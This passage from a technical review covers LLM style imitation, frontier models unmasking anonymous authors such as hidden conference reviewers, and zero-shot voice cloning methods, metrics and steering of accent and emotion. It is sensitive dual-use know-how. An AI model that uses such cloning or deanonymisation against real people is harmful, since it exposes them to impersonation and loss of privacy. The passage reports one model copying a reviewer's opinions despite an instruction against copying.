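The step size is $\eta$, and $M_{t\leftarrow s}$ determines how a correction at position $s$ should affect the current position $t$. To estimate $M_{t\leftarrow s}$, the researchers run the model several times with random parts switched off and record which predictions change together.

This method scored 0.335 on Qwen and 0.287 on Llama, slightly above fine-tuning on both, so changing the weights is not essential. But both the method and fine-tuning could use more of an author's writing than prompting, which had only five samples. With a quarter of the text, the method's score on Qwen fell to 0.288. Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore be due to the amount of text.

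None of these studies compares the two methods on the strongest models of late 2026, which are far better at recognising authors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 reviews, one at a time, that a machine-learning conference had never made public. It named the reviewer in 55 percent of cases without a list of candidates. Success depended on how familiar the model was with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 92 percent of stories by authors it said it knew well, but fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it said it did not know at all.

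A sample from a well-known writer may work the way the facts about Hitler did, by pointing to someone the model learned about in training, although recognising a style is easier than producing it.

### Whether topic and opinions come along

Some of the sentences Gemini copied were opinions. One reviewer had written, "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great", and Gemini repeated it in a review of something else. It also applied a reviewer's complaint about an oven to another product. The prompt gave only a product category, so Gemini had to generate the rest of the content, and the samples contained many opinions it could reuse.

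The summaries that Wang and colleagues supplied left less room for borrowing content from the samples. GPT-4o's texts were about as close in meaning to the real ones with samples (0.77) as without them (0.76), so the samples did not move the content away from the originals. A similarity score for a whole text could easily miss one borrowed opinion, though. Some prompts forbid borrowing outright. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) reproduces one that tells the model to use the style of the examples without leaking any of their information into the output. Gemini's response to the ban on copying shows that such instructions can fail.

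Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text with an AI only partly hid its author, because clues in the content survived. Their models could also identify separately who had the ideas for a text and who wrote the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 was correct about the prose 94 percent of the time and about the ideas 97 percent.

Separating a person's style from their opinions is much harder than telling a human's ideas from an AI's. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether that separation is possible at all. The keeper's final clause, "which the council calls progress", is both a grammatical habit and an opinion of the council. A model that writes a ferry timetable in his style can keep such a clause only by including a complaint.

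## How a voice prompt sets the speaker

A recording mixes a person's voice with the words, mood and background noise of one moment, much as a writing sample mixes a person's style with their opinions. A model that reads new text aloud in that voice has to reproduce it without repeating the recorded words. Researchers call this task zero-shot text-to-speech because the model was not trained on the speaker. The model can continue the recording as if the same person had kept talking, fill in a gap next to it, or work from a short numerical summary of it.

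### Continuing the recording

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treated speech generation as a language-modelling problem. Its tokens came from EnCodec, an audio codec (a program that compresses and restores sound). EnCodec converts each second of audio, made up of 24,000 samples, into 75 frames of eight tokens each. Each of the eight tokens comes from its own codebook, a list of 1,024 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later token describes the error left by the tokens before it.

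A three-second voice prompt therefore becomes

$$3\times 75\times 8=1{,}800\ \text{tokens}$$

in 225 frames of eight. Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the whole prompt takes up 18,000 bits, a sixty-fourth of the size of the uncompressed recording. To read a new sentence in the prompt's voice, VALL-E goes through these steps:

1. It converts the prompt's transcript and the new sentence into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and joins them into one sequence.
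2. It adds the prompt's 225 first-codebook tokens, as if it had already spoken that part.
3. One network predicts the next first-codebook token again and again until the new sentence is finished.
4. A second network fills in the other seven codebooks, one codebook at a time, using all 1,800 prompt tokens.
5. EnCodec turns the new tokens back into sound.

VALL-E continues in the voice of the prompt without any instruction to imitate it. The model was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobook recordings from about 7,000 speakers, and a recording that starts in one voice usually continues in it. The best prediction after a voice prompt is therefore more speech in the same voice, much as the best prediction after twelve grumpy answers is another grumpy answer.

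Removing the prompt from the first network lowered similarity to the speaker from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second network still had the prompt. With the correct first-codebook tokens from a real recording, the second network reached a similarity of 0.541 without a voice prompt and 0.732 with one. These tokens, the coarsest layer, evidently carry a large part of a speaker's identity.

A model can copy a voice from a prompt only if its tokens preserve that voice. GSLM, an older system whose tokens keep the words but discard most of the information about the speaker, scored 0.126 for speaker similarity, compared with 0.580 for VALL-E in the same test.

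EnCodec's tokens also preserve things a user may not want. If the prompt had an echo, VALL-E's new speech had one too, and an emotion such as anger could carry over. The evidence for both is published samples rather than measurements. VALL-E also slurred, skipped or repeated some words, because nothing forced it to go through the text in order. A speech recogniser got 5.9 percent of the words in VALL-E's speech wrong, and 2.2 percent of those in real recordings.

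Later systems use fewer tokens. The slower tokenizer in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* produces 16 tokens for each 80-millisecond step, one from each codebook, so a three-second prompt takes about 600. Its designers trained the first codebook to capture mainly the content of the speech, and the other 15 to capture the acoustic detail and prosody.

### Filling in a gap

*F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) represents speech as a mel spectrogram instead of tokens. A mel spectrogram is a grid that records how strong the sound is in each frequency band during each short frame of time. With 100 bands and about 94 frames a second, a three-second prompt becomes roughly 28,000 numbers. *ZipVoice* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same general method in a network about a third of the size.

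During training, the software hides 70 to 100 percent of a recording's frames, and the network learns to restore them from the remaining frames and the full transcript. When someone uses the system, the voice prompt supplies the visible frames, and the audio of the new sentence is the hidden part.

The network restores the hidden frames gradually, by a method called flow matching. Let $f$ be the spectrogram of the real recording and $\varepsilon$ a grid of random noise of the same size. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture

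$$x=t\cdot f+(1-t)\cdot\varepsilon$$

goes from pure noise to clean speech in a straight line, at the constant rate $f-\varepsilon$. The network receives this mixture along with the clean visible frames and the text, and learns to predict the rate. Its training loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left\|\,m\odot\big(v(t,x;c)-(f-\varepsilon)\big)\right\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction, $c$ is the clean frames and the text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over recordings, noise, masks and values of $t$. The mask $m$ is 1 for hidden frames and 0 for visible ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the grids entry by entry, so errors in the visible frames do not add to the loss.

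To generate speech, the system starts with a grid of noise that covers both the prompt and the new sentence. It then moves the whole grid a small distance in the predicted direction, 32 times in F5-TTS and 16 in ZipVoice. The network processes the prompt and the new speech together, so every new frame can draw on every frame of the prompt. At the end, the system throws away the prompt's part of the grid and converts the rest into sound.

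The system also has to fix the length of the new speech before it starts. Both F5-TTS and ZipVoice estimate it from the prompt:

$$T_{\text{new}}=T_{\text{prompt}}\times\frac{\text{length of the new text}}{\text{length of the prompt's transcript}}$$

If a grandmother takes 6 seconds to say 60 characters in the prompt, a 200-character sentence gets 20 seconds. This calculation gives the clone her overall speaking rate, so a long hesitation in the prompt would slow all of its speech, even if she normally speaks quickly.

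Developers can also make the model follow the prompt more strongly. With a technique called classifier-free guidance, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and text, $v_c$, and another without them, $v_0$. The system then exaggerates the difference:

$$v=v_c+\alpha\,(v_c-v_0)$$

F5-TTS uses $\alpha=2$, so predictions of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it become $0.5 + 2(0.5 - 0.4) = 0.7$. In the early steps, ZipVoice leaves only the text out of the second prediction, which strengthens the influence of the words. In later steps, it leaves out both text and voice. Zhu and colleagues chose this schedule to balance clear words against a close match to the speaker.

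The early steps seem to settle the outline of the speech. In one experiment, Chen, Niu and colleagues started generation from a mixture that was 10 percent prompt recording instead of pure noise, and asked for different words. With evenly spaced steps, F5-TTS repeated the words of the prompt. It normally spaces its steps by the rule $t=1-\cos(\pi u/2)$, where $u$ rises evenly from 0 to 1, so half of them fall in the first 29 percent of the path. With this spacing, it spoke the requested words. A prompt from another speaker could also override the timbre leaked from the starting mixture when the steps were spaced this way.

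An infilling model can also fail to separate the voice from the words. A small version of E2 TTS trained on Mandarin consistently failed on 7 percent of test sentences, with error rates above 50 percent. These failures disappeared without the voice prompt. F5-TTS, which is based on E2 TTS, processes the text separately before combining it with the sound. Its overall error rate in the same test was 4.2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for E2 TTS.

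### Reducing the recording to a vector

A speaker encoder is a network that produces a speaker embedding. It typically computes features for each short slice of sound, then pools them over time, which removes most of the information about their order. Many encoders are trained to distinguish speakers, so they should produce similar vectors for two recordings of one person, whatever the person says.

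Developers can use a ready-made encoder or train one together with the speech generator. Qwen3-TTS trains them together, so the encoder can learn to keep whatever helps the generator reproduce a voice. The vector contains no sequence of words that the model could repeat by mistake, and the system doesn't need a transcript of the prompt. But pooling is likely to remove the pauses and emphasis of a particular sentence, which is probably why Qwen3-TTS preserves prosody better by continuation.

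In 2023, VALL-E, which continues the voice prompt, scored 0.580 for speaker similarity, compared with 0.337 for YourTTS, which used a speaker encoder. But VALL-E had trained on more than a hundred times as much speech, so the gap is weak evidence that continuation is the better method. The difference in training may also explain why VALL-E continued the echo in a prompt while YourTTS produced clean speech. The VALL-E researchers think their system learned to do this because its training data covered more recording conditions.

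| Method | What the generator receives | What it tends to copy | What it tends to lose or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The prompt's tokens and transcript | Voice, pace, mood and room echo | Loses detail that the codec can't encode; may skip or repeat words |
| Infilling | The prompt's spectrogram and transcript | Voice and average speaking rate | Loses fine detail; may mix up voice and text, or copy an untypical pace |
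| Speaker encoder | One vector | Timbre and pitch range | Loses most of the rhythm, which the generator must supply |

The boundaries between the methods are not strict, since systems can combine them and are trained differently, but the table suggests that no method is best for everyone. For the grandmother's audiobook, a family might want continuation because it copies her way of telling a story. If the only recording is an angry voicemail from a tiled bathroom, the speaker encoder may be the better choice because it discards more of the anger and echo.

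Li, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *DisCo-Speech* that continuation copies the prompt closely because ordinary codecs mix timbre and prosody in the same tokens, so users can't control one without the other.

### The drifting copy of the prompt

During generation, a system like F5-TTS keeps two copies of the prompt. The clean recording stays fixed, while the prompt's part of the noisy grid changes at every step along with the new speech. In training, this second copy always lies exactly on the straight path from noise to recording. In generation, the network's own predictions move it, and the training loss never corrected those predictions for visible frames.

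In *Prompt-Consistency Inference for Zero-Shot Flow-Matching Text-to-Speech Models*, Zadorozhnyy, Goksen and colleagues (2026) found that the working copy departs from its path, which they call prompt drift. This happens while the system generates a single passage, so it differs from a gradual change of voice over a long recording. The system discards the working copy at the end, but the network uses it as input at every step, so an error there can affect the new speech.

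The correct path is known, because the system has both the recording and the noise it started from. At step $i$, the prompt's part of the grid should be

$$p_i=t_i f+(1-t_i)\,\varepsilon$$

where $f$ and $\varepsilon$ now cover only the prompt. The drift $\delta_i$ is the actual value minus this one, $x_i-p_i$. A step of size $h_i$ moves the actual value by $h_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the network's prediction for the prompt, and the correct value by $h_i(f-\varepsilon)$:

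$$x_{i+1}=x_i+h_i v_i,\qquad p_{i+1}=p_i+h_i(f-\varepsilon)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the update for the error:

$$\delta_{i+1}=\delta_i+h_i\big[v_i-(f-\varepsilon)\big]$$

Each step thus keeps the old error and adds a new one, which may increase the total or partly cancel it. Replacing the working copy with $p_i$ before every step corrects this by setting $\delta_i$ to zero. The network then always receives the correct value, and only the latest step's error remains afterwards.

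A made-up example with a single number shows the difference. The noise is 0.2 and the recording is 1.0, so the correct rate is 0.8, but the network always predicts 0.6. The table lists the errors immediately after each step of 0.25.

| $t$ | Correct value | Value without resetting | Error without resetting | Error with resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
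| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The method needs no training and no extra runs of the network. Zadorozhnyy and colleagues tested it on published versions of E2 TTS, F5-TTS and ZipVoice, and on a faster version of ZipVoice that needs only eight or four steps. They used three standard test sets of 1,088 to 2,020 sentences each. They generated each sentence with and without resetting, using the same noise and settings. The table gives the average similarity to the speaker without and with resetting.

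| System and number of steps | LibriSpeech-PC (English) | Seed-TTS English | Seed-TTS Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 TTS, 32 | 0.692 → 0.698 | 0.706 → 0.712 | 0.733 → 0.742 |
| F5-TTS, 32 | 0.655 → 0.674 | 0.664 → 0.685 | 0.750 → 0.765 |
| ZipVoice, 16 | 0.665 → 0.676 | 0.696 → 0.694 | 0.750 → 0.761 |
| Fast ZipVoice, 8 | 0.645 → 0.657 | 0.670 → 0.684 | 0.739 → 0.746 |
| Fast ZipVoice, 4 | 0.649 → 0.658 | 0.679 → 0.684 | 0.747 → 0.751 |
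| Real recordings | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.755 |

Similarity rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It fell slightly for ZipVoice with 16 steps on Seed-TTS English, though word errors still fell there, from 1.70 to 1.56 percent. Word errors also fell in 14 comparisons, and stayed the same for E2 TTS on Seed-TTS English. The largest gain in similarity, for F5-TTS on Seed-TTS English, closed 30 percent of the gap to real recordings.

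All these gains are below 0.05, and Alania-2's developers don't read much into differences smaller than that. But each average covers more than a thousand sentences, and nearly all the differences are in the same direction, so the effect is probably real. The researchers used only automatic measures, so it is unclear whether a listener would notice.

They also tracked the drift at each step of the eight-step ZipVoice. Without resetting, it grew during generation. Resetting also kept the new speech closer to the path for a real recording, even though the method never changes that part of the grid directly. This second comparison is rough because it matched the two only in length, not sound by sound.

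Resetting only in the second half of the process gave most of the improvement in similarity. This may be because the late steps add the fine detail of a voice, which would fit the experiment with leaked words. But a late reset also removes any error left over from the first half, so the result doesn't prove that voices take shape late.

### What speaker similarity measures

All the similarity scores above come from speaker encoders used as judges. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes the usual procedure. An encoder built to verify speakers, such as one based on WavLM Large, turns the reference recording and the generated speech into vectors $a$ and $b$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

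$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96.

Two real recordings of the same person had an average similarity score of only 0.690 on LibriSpeech-PC and 0.755 on Seed-TTS Chinese, so a score of 0.69 does not mean a 69 percent match. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) notes that the scale also depends on the encoder, and therefore evaluates its synthetic voices with several encoders separately.

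The choice of encoder can reverse a finding. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested how well speech systems clone queer and transgender voices compared with other voices. For one system, ZONOS, the clones of queer and transgender voices scored significantly better than the clones of other voices with one encoder, significantly worse with a second, and not significantly different with a third.

The best systems now score about as high as real recordings on speaker similarity, or higher. In the F5-TTS comparison, a system called Seed-TTS scored 0.790 on an English test where real recordings scored 0.73. A clone can score higher because a speaker's recorded voice changes with mood, health and microphone, so the clone can resemble one particular recording more closely than the speaker's other recordings do.

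Human listeners' ratings can show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues' listeners rated similarity on a five-point scale, giving ZipVoice 3.94 and real recordings 3.36. In the English F5-TTS tests, listeners rated clones and real recordings about equally, at 3.89 and 3.91. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) describes automatic scores as saturated among the strongest systems, so they no longer separate good systems from better ones.

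Longer prompts raise the similarity score partly for reasons unrelated to cloning. In a test with 108 speakers, VALL-E's score rose from 0.382 with a three-second prompt to 0.484 with a ten-second one, while the score for real recordings rose from 0.546 to 0.620. A longer recording evidently lets the encoder represent the voice more reliably, so only part of VALL-E's gain is likely to reflect better imitation.

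A high score is also weak evidence that the clone speaks in the same manner. An encoder for verifying speakers has to recognise a person whether they are hurried or relaxed, so its training rewards it for ignoring such differences. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used encoders capture mainly timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. The paper proposes a separate measure of a speaker's rhythm, called U3D.

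In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-TTS's speaker encoder for timbre and added a second encoder that summarises minutes of speech in 32 vectors to capture how a person talks. They compared this system, given ten minutes of speech, with ordinary Qwen3-TTS, given ten seconds. Listeners rated how closely the prosody matched a real recording of the same sentence.

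| Language and system | Speaker similarity | Listeners' rating of prosody (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen3-TTS | 0.77 | 3.13 |
| English, with the second encoder | 0.78 | 3.53 |
| Chinese, Qwen3-TTS | 0.56 | 2.94 |
| Chinese, with the second encoder | 0.57 | 3.53 |

The rating covers only 100 sentences with three listeners each, and the new system had extra training as well as a longer prompt. These limitations don't affect the point about the score, which hardly moved even though listeners heard a clear improvement. When the researchers gave the new system prompts ranging from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, most measures of prosody improved as the prompts lengthened to about ten minutes, but similarity stayed roughly flat.

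The high similarity scores in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* support its claim that the system captures timbre, but not its claim that the system also captures prosody. If the grandmother always pauses before the end of a joke, a clone that doesn't pause could score as high as one that does.

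## Separating the voice from accent, emotion and rhythm

Suppose the only recording of the grandmother is an angry voicemail from a tiled bathroom. It combines her timbre, accent, mood and pace with the echo of the room, and nothing in it indicates which of these her family wants to hear in an audiobook. The boundaries between some of these traits are also unclear. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of whether a husky voice belongs to timbre or style, and leaves it open. The huskiness could be permanent or come from a cold, and one short recording isn't enough to tell which.

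### More speech from the same person

The simplest remedy is a longer recording. A few seconds are enough for timbre, which changes little from one sentence to the next, but habits of pausing and emphasis show up only over many sentences. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark for long voice prompts with 17 Chinese and 20 English speakers. It has 64 hours of speech to use as prompts and 2,728 test sentences. For each test sentence there is a real recording of the same person saying it, so the researchers could compare the clone's delivery with the speaker's own, word by word. For pace, they used

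$$\left|\log\frac{r_{\text{clone}}}{r_{\text{real}}}\right|$$

where $r$ is the number of words (or Chinese characters) per second. A value of 0.155 means that the clone is about 17 percent too fast or too slow. Other measures compare the pauses between the same two words, which words stand out, and how the pitch rises and falls.

This benchmark is the source of the earlier finding that prosody improves with prompts of up to about ten minutes, while timbre similarity stays flat. But a long prompt alone is not enough. An early version of the researchers' system could take in ten minutes of speech, but in Chinese it matched the speaker's pace and intonation no better than ordinary Qwen3-TTS did with ten seconds. The improvement came after another round of training, in which the system learned to imitate a copy of Qwen3-TTS fine-tuned on about 20 hours of one expressive game-voice performer.

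The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS for each of the 37 speakers. The errors in the table are wrong characters for Chinese and wrong words for English.

| System | Speech from the speaker | Errors, Chinese | Errors, English | Prosody rating, Chinese (1–5) | Prosody rating, English (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-TTS | 10 seconds | 0.73% | 1.32% | 2.94 | 3.13 |
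| Fine-tuned for each speaker | 1.7 hours on average | 1.78% | 1.93% | 3.47 | 3.27 |
| Long prompt, early version | 10 minutes | 1.29% | 1.95% | 3.24 | 3.20 |
| Long prompt, final version | 10 minutes | 1.03% | 1.64% | 3.53 | 3.53 |

Fine-tuning improved every measure of prosody but more than doubled the errors in Chinese. Adapting a model to one person's recordings may weaken its general pronunciation. The final long-prompt system beat fine-tuning on six of eight prosody measures in each language, though some margins were tiny (0.137 against 0.139 for pace in Chinese). It also made more errors than ordinary Qwen3-TTS. However, it matched the speaker's delivery about as closely as fine-tuning did, with a tenth of the speech and no training for each new person.

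Some of those ten minutes are more useful than others for a given sentence. When Chen and colleagues compared recordings by the same speaker, sentences with similar wording were closer in prosody than random ones 62.6 percent of the time. Their system therefore uses the text it is about to read to select most of its information about prosody. If the sentence has the grandmother asking who ate the last biscuit, other questions she has asked are a better guide than her account of a train journey.

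### Separate channels for timbre and prosody

A longer recording can't make the grandmother read in an actor's style. For that, a system has to take timbre from one recording and prosody from another. DisCo-Speech, which Li and colleagues designed for this purpose, passes speech through three encoders and trains each to keep a different part of it:

- The content encoder has to preserve enough for a classifier to identify the phonemes.
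- The prosody encoder first has to capture pitch, and then adds what pitch misses. A second classifier tries to recognise the speaker from the result, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail.
- The timbre encoder has to identify the speaker. It gets only 48 tokens for the whole recording, which leaves little room for changes from moment to moment.

A further penalty discourages overlap between the channels. For prosody and timbre it is

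$$L=\Big(\text{average}\,\big|\cos(p,t)\big|-\beta\Big)^2$$

where $p$ and $t$ are the vectors for prosody and timbre. With $\beta=0$, training pushes the two towards being perpendicular. A small positive $\beta$ allows a little overlap. The researchers set it to 0.0001 for prosody and timbre and to 0.01 for prosody and content, since stress and tone depend on the words. The system then merges content and prosody into one stream of tokens. A language model continues this stream from the style recording, and a decoder adds the timbre of the other speaker.

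Li and colleagues converted 60 expressive recordings into 28 other voices to see how much timbre remained in the prosody channel. If the original speaker's timbre leaks through, the result sounds less like the target voice.

| Penalty on overlap | Similarity to the target voice | Match with the original pitch | Automatic quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.91 |
| Small overlap allowed | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3.98 |
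| No overlap allowed | 0.69 | 0.52 | 3.83 |

The strict penalty changed the voice most cleanly but lost some of the pitch pattern and quality. This effect is surprisingly large for a change in $\beta$ of at most 0.01, and repeated training runs would show how much of it is due to chance.

Emotion is harder to separate from the voice than storytelling style is, because it also changes the timbre. Ten expert listeners compared DisCo-Speech with IndexTTS 2, another system that takes voice and delivery from separate recordings. For emotional speech, they preferred DisCo-Speech on timbre (42.5 to 33.7 percent) and IndexTTS 2 slightly on prosody (38.5 to 36.0 percent), with the rest undecided. Li and colleagues think IndexTTS 2 conveys strong emotion partly by copying some of the timbre of the speaker in the emotion recording.

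FC-TTS starts from an existing codec that splits speech into a speaker vector and separate tokens for prosody, content and acoustic detail, but it uses only the speaker vector and the prosody tokens. One network turns the text and the speaker vector into a blurry spectrogram, and a second sharpens it using the prosody tokens. Without the detail tokens, much of the room sound is lost, so the output tends towards the average acoustics of the audiobooks in the training data. That would help with the bathroom voicemail, but the detail tokens also carry some of the timbre. Leaving them out may be one reason FC-TTS scored 0.60 for speaker similarity in ordinary cloning, compared with 0.67 for a version of F5-TTS trained on the same audiobooks.

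In training, the speaker vector and the prosody tokens describe the same recording, so FC-TTS gets little training on pairs from different recordings. Lee and colleagues added two networks that recover both inputs from the finished spectrogram, and they penalise FC-TTS when the recovery fails. Without this penalty, the word error rate on emotional speech rose from 0.30 to 9.36 percent and speaker similarity fell from 0.37 to 0.21.

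Two tests on acted emotional speech measured how well FC-TTS separates prosody from timbre. The first combined the actors' prosody with the timbre of two audiobook readers. Similarity to the intended reader was 0.48 with FC-TTS, compared with 0.27 when the codec's own decoder combined the two, and listeners preferred FC-TTS on timbre by 66.1 to 10.7 percent. The second test took the prosody from an actor's emotional recording and the timbre from a neutral one. Listeners found the result closer to the emotional delivery than the output of F5-TTS, which used only the emotional recording, by 65.5 to 8.9 percent. However, speaker similarity was lower for FC-TTS (0.47) than for F5-TTS (0.57).

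Neither test directly measures how much of the wrong speaker's voice remains. The first measures closeness to the intended voice. In the second, both recordings come from the same actor, so leaked timbre would not hurt the result. The actors also spoke only two sentences, which is a narrow basis for claims about prosody.

### Steering the emotion

Developers can also steer a model's activations without retraining it, as researchers do with personas in language models. In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with F5-TTS and two other flow-matching systems. They had each system speak random sentences using neutral and emotional voice prompts, then subtracted the average neutral activations from the average emotional ones.

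This gives a different vector for each position in the sequence, and not all of them carry emotion. The researchers therefore tried the positions one at a time, adding each vector to neutral speech and having an emotion recogniser score the result. They kept the 200 best, weighted them by score and summed them into one direction $s$. To make speech angrier, say, they replaced an activation $x$ with

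$$\hat{x}=f\,(x+\alpha s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $f$ rescales the result to the original length of $x$. The code in their appendix changes only the positions that hold the voice prompt. The new speech apparently becomes angry because the network processes it together with a prompt that now looks angry.

With $\alpha=2$ in F5-TTS, similarity to recordings of the intended emotion rose from 0.055 to 0.275. Speaker similarity barely fell, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the word error rate rose from 2.14 to 2.79 percent. The emotion score averages two recognisers. One was also used to choose the positions, but the other gave a similar result. At $\alpha=3$, some of the speech became unintelligible.

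Steering five layers spread through the network worked better than steering a block of neighbouring layers. Steering only the first third of the 32 generation steps had little effect, and the later steps mattered more. This fits the earlier evidence that F5-TTS determines the words early.

The same direction can remove an emotion from the prompt:

$$\hat{x}=f\,\big(x-\beta\,(s\cdot x)\,s\big)$$

Here $s\cdot x$ measures how much of the emotion the activation contains, so a calm prompt changes less than a furious one. The code gives $s$ a length of 1, so $\beta=1$ would remove the emotion's component exactly, but Xie and colleagues used 2.5. An activation with 4 units of anger would end up with $4-2.5\times4=-6$ before rescaling, so this pushes the speech well past neutral. The speech still came out closer to neutral recordings, with similarity rising from 0.04 to 0.26 in F5-TTS. The need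 for such a strong push may mean that the direction captures only part of the emotion.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, trained the shift instead of computing it from averages. For each emotion, their system learns a matrix that turns the current activation into a steering vector specific to that activation. The rest of the model stays fixed. An emotion recogniser identified the intended emotion in 74.3 percent of the steered speech, compared with 69.7 percent of the original model's speech, while the word error rate rose from 7.4 to 7.9 percent.

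Tripling the strength raised recognition only to 75.9 percent, while the word error rate reached 11.6 percent. Sadness and surprise became easier to recognise, but happiness became harder. When listeners compared weaker and stronger versions of happy speech, they picked the stronger one as more emotional 48.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. A strength control may therefore work for some emotions and do little for others.

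### Removing an accent

Accent is harder to isolate because a speaker usually has only one, so a direction for the accent can easily include the person's timbre. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, tried to remove a Mandarin accent from English speech in Qwen3-TTS. They used recordings of the same sentences by four Americans, whose accent they treat as neutral, and four native speakers of Mandarin. They cloned all eight voices, averaged the activations over the generated speech and subtracted the American average from the Mandarin one to get an accent direction. They then subtracted this direction from the activations at one layer during generation.

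Four people per group are too few to average out individual voices, so the researchers disguised about 70 percent of the prompts by randomly shifting the pitch and resonances and changing the balance of frequencies. This alters the timbre but leaves most of the accent. The disguise raised speaker similarity from 0.70 to 0.73 with 40 samples, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 with 4,000.

Of the seven layers tested, layer 15 of 28 gave the best balance. The table shows results for the larger of two versions of Qwen3-TTS.

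| Measure | Without steering | With steering at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as Mandarin-accented | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Classified as American | 1.1% | 88.7% |
| Speaker similarity | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Word errors | 3.40% | 2.24% |

The fall in similarity could mean that the timbre changed, or just that the speaker encoder responds to accent. To find out, Yang and Hansen located the directions in which the encoder's average vectors differed between seven accents. They then removed those directions from each speaker vector $e$:

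$$e'=e-VV^{\top}e$$

The columns of $V$ are the accent directions. Removing accent shrank the loss of similarity from 0.08 to 0.06, so accent explains only about a quarter of it. The rest probably reflects real changes to the voice, and the researchers heard some shifts in pitch and prosody. But the changes were rarely large enough to make the clone sound like a different person. At a threshold that separates speakers, 99.1 percent of the steered clones still matched the original person under the corrected encoder, and 95.4 percent did under a second encoder. Thirteen listeners also rated timbre similarity above 4.1 out of 5.

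Results were less clear for new speakers with a wider range of English skills. Steering raised the share of clones classified as American from 0 to 48.9 percent and cut the word error rate from 56.4 to 32.4 percent. However, the classifier detected a Mandarin accent in only 3.1 percent of the unsteered clones, although all the speakers were native Mandarin speakers. It evidently works poorly on these recordings, so the fall in word errors is better evidence that the speech changed. Steering also raised the failure rate from 3 to 8 percent, because the model sometimes never produced the token that ends the speech. Doubling the steering strength caused more of these failures when the researchers steered early layers, and generally changed the speaker's voice much more.

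### Looking for single traits inside a speech model

These steering methods start with a trait and look for its direction, while a sparse autoencoder starts with the activations. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on CosyVoice3, each with 16,384 features, of which 50 can be active at once.

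Some features respond to text, such as the word "British" in a description of a voice. Others respond to sounds, such as laughter or the consonant /k/. Mixed features respond to both, for example to stutters in the transcript and in the audio. Google's Gemini wrote a label for each feature from its five strongest examples. It then rated how well other examples fitted the label, without being shown which ones came from that feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the labels at layer 20 scored 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones.

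Even these scores may be too high, because the same model wrote and tested the labels. The labels scored lowest for mixed features, which matters because these features might show how the model turns words into sound. Mixed features made up 47 percent of the features at layer 12, in the middle of the network, but only 4 percent at layer 20.

A few features nevertheless worked well as controls. At layer 20, strengthening one raised a detector's probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Another moved the estimated probability that the speaker was male from 0.629 up to 0.944 or down to 0.063. A third stretched speech that normally lasted 3.96 seconds to 10.57 seconds, or compressed it to 2.75. The researchers report that changing the pace preserved the words, but they don't give speaker-similarity scores, so it is unclear whether the voice still sounded like the same person. The paper's main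 text says that steering leaves the voice prompt unchanged, but its appendix says that steering alters the prompt too.

The researchers also tested whether a single feature could distinguish accented, emotional or laughing speech from neutral speech. Accent was easiest to detect around layers 8 to 12, and emotion and laughter around layers 12 to 16, which suggests that the traits are most distinct at different depths. But the neutral clips came from one collection and the other clips from different ones, so a feature that responded to the microphone or the room could pass this test without representing accent.

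### Choosing the delivery from the text

Users often don't want to copy the prosody of any recording. A flat recording tends to produce a flat clone, even when the text calls for shouting. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) trained Qwen3-TTS to take the speaker's voice from the recording and the delivery from the text.

The first stage used about 20,000 pairs of recordings in 500 voices. Each pair contained an expressive reading by a Google speech model, converted to the right voice, and a reading by Qwen3-TTS. Training made the expressive reading more probable relative to the other. In the second stage, the model produced several versions of each sentence and received rewards for suitable prosody, sound quality, correct words and similarity to the speaker.

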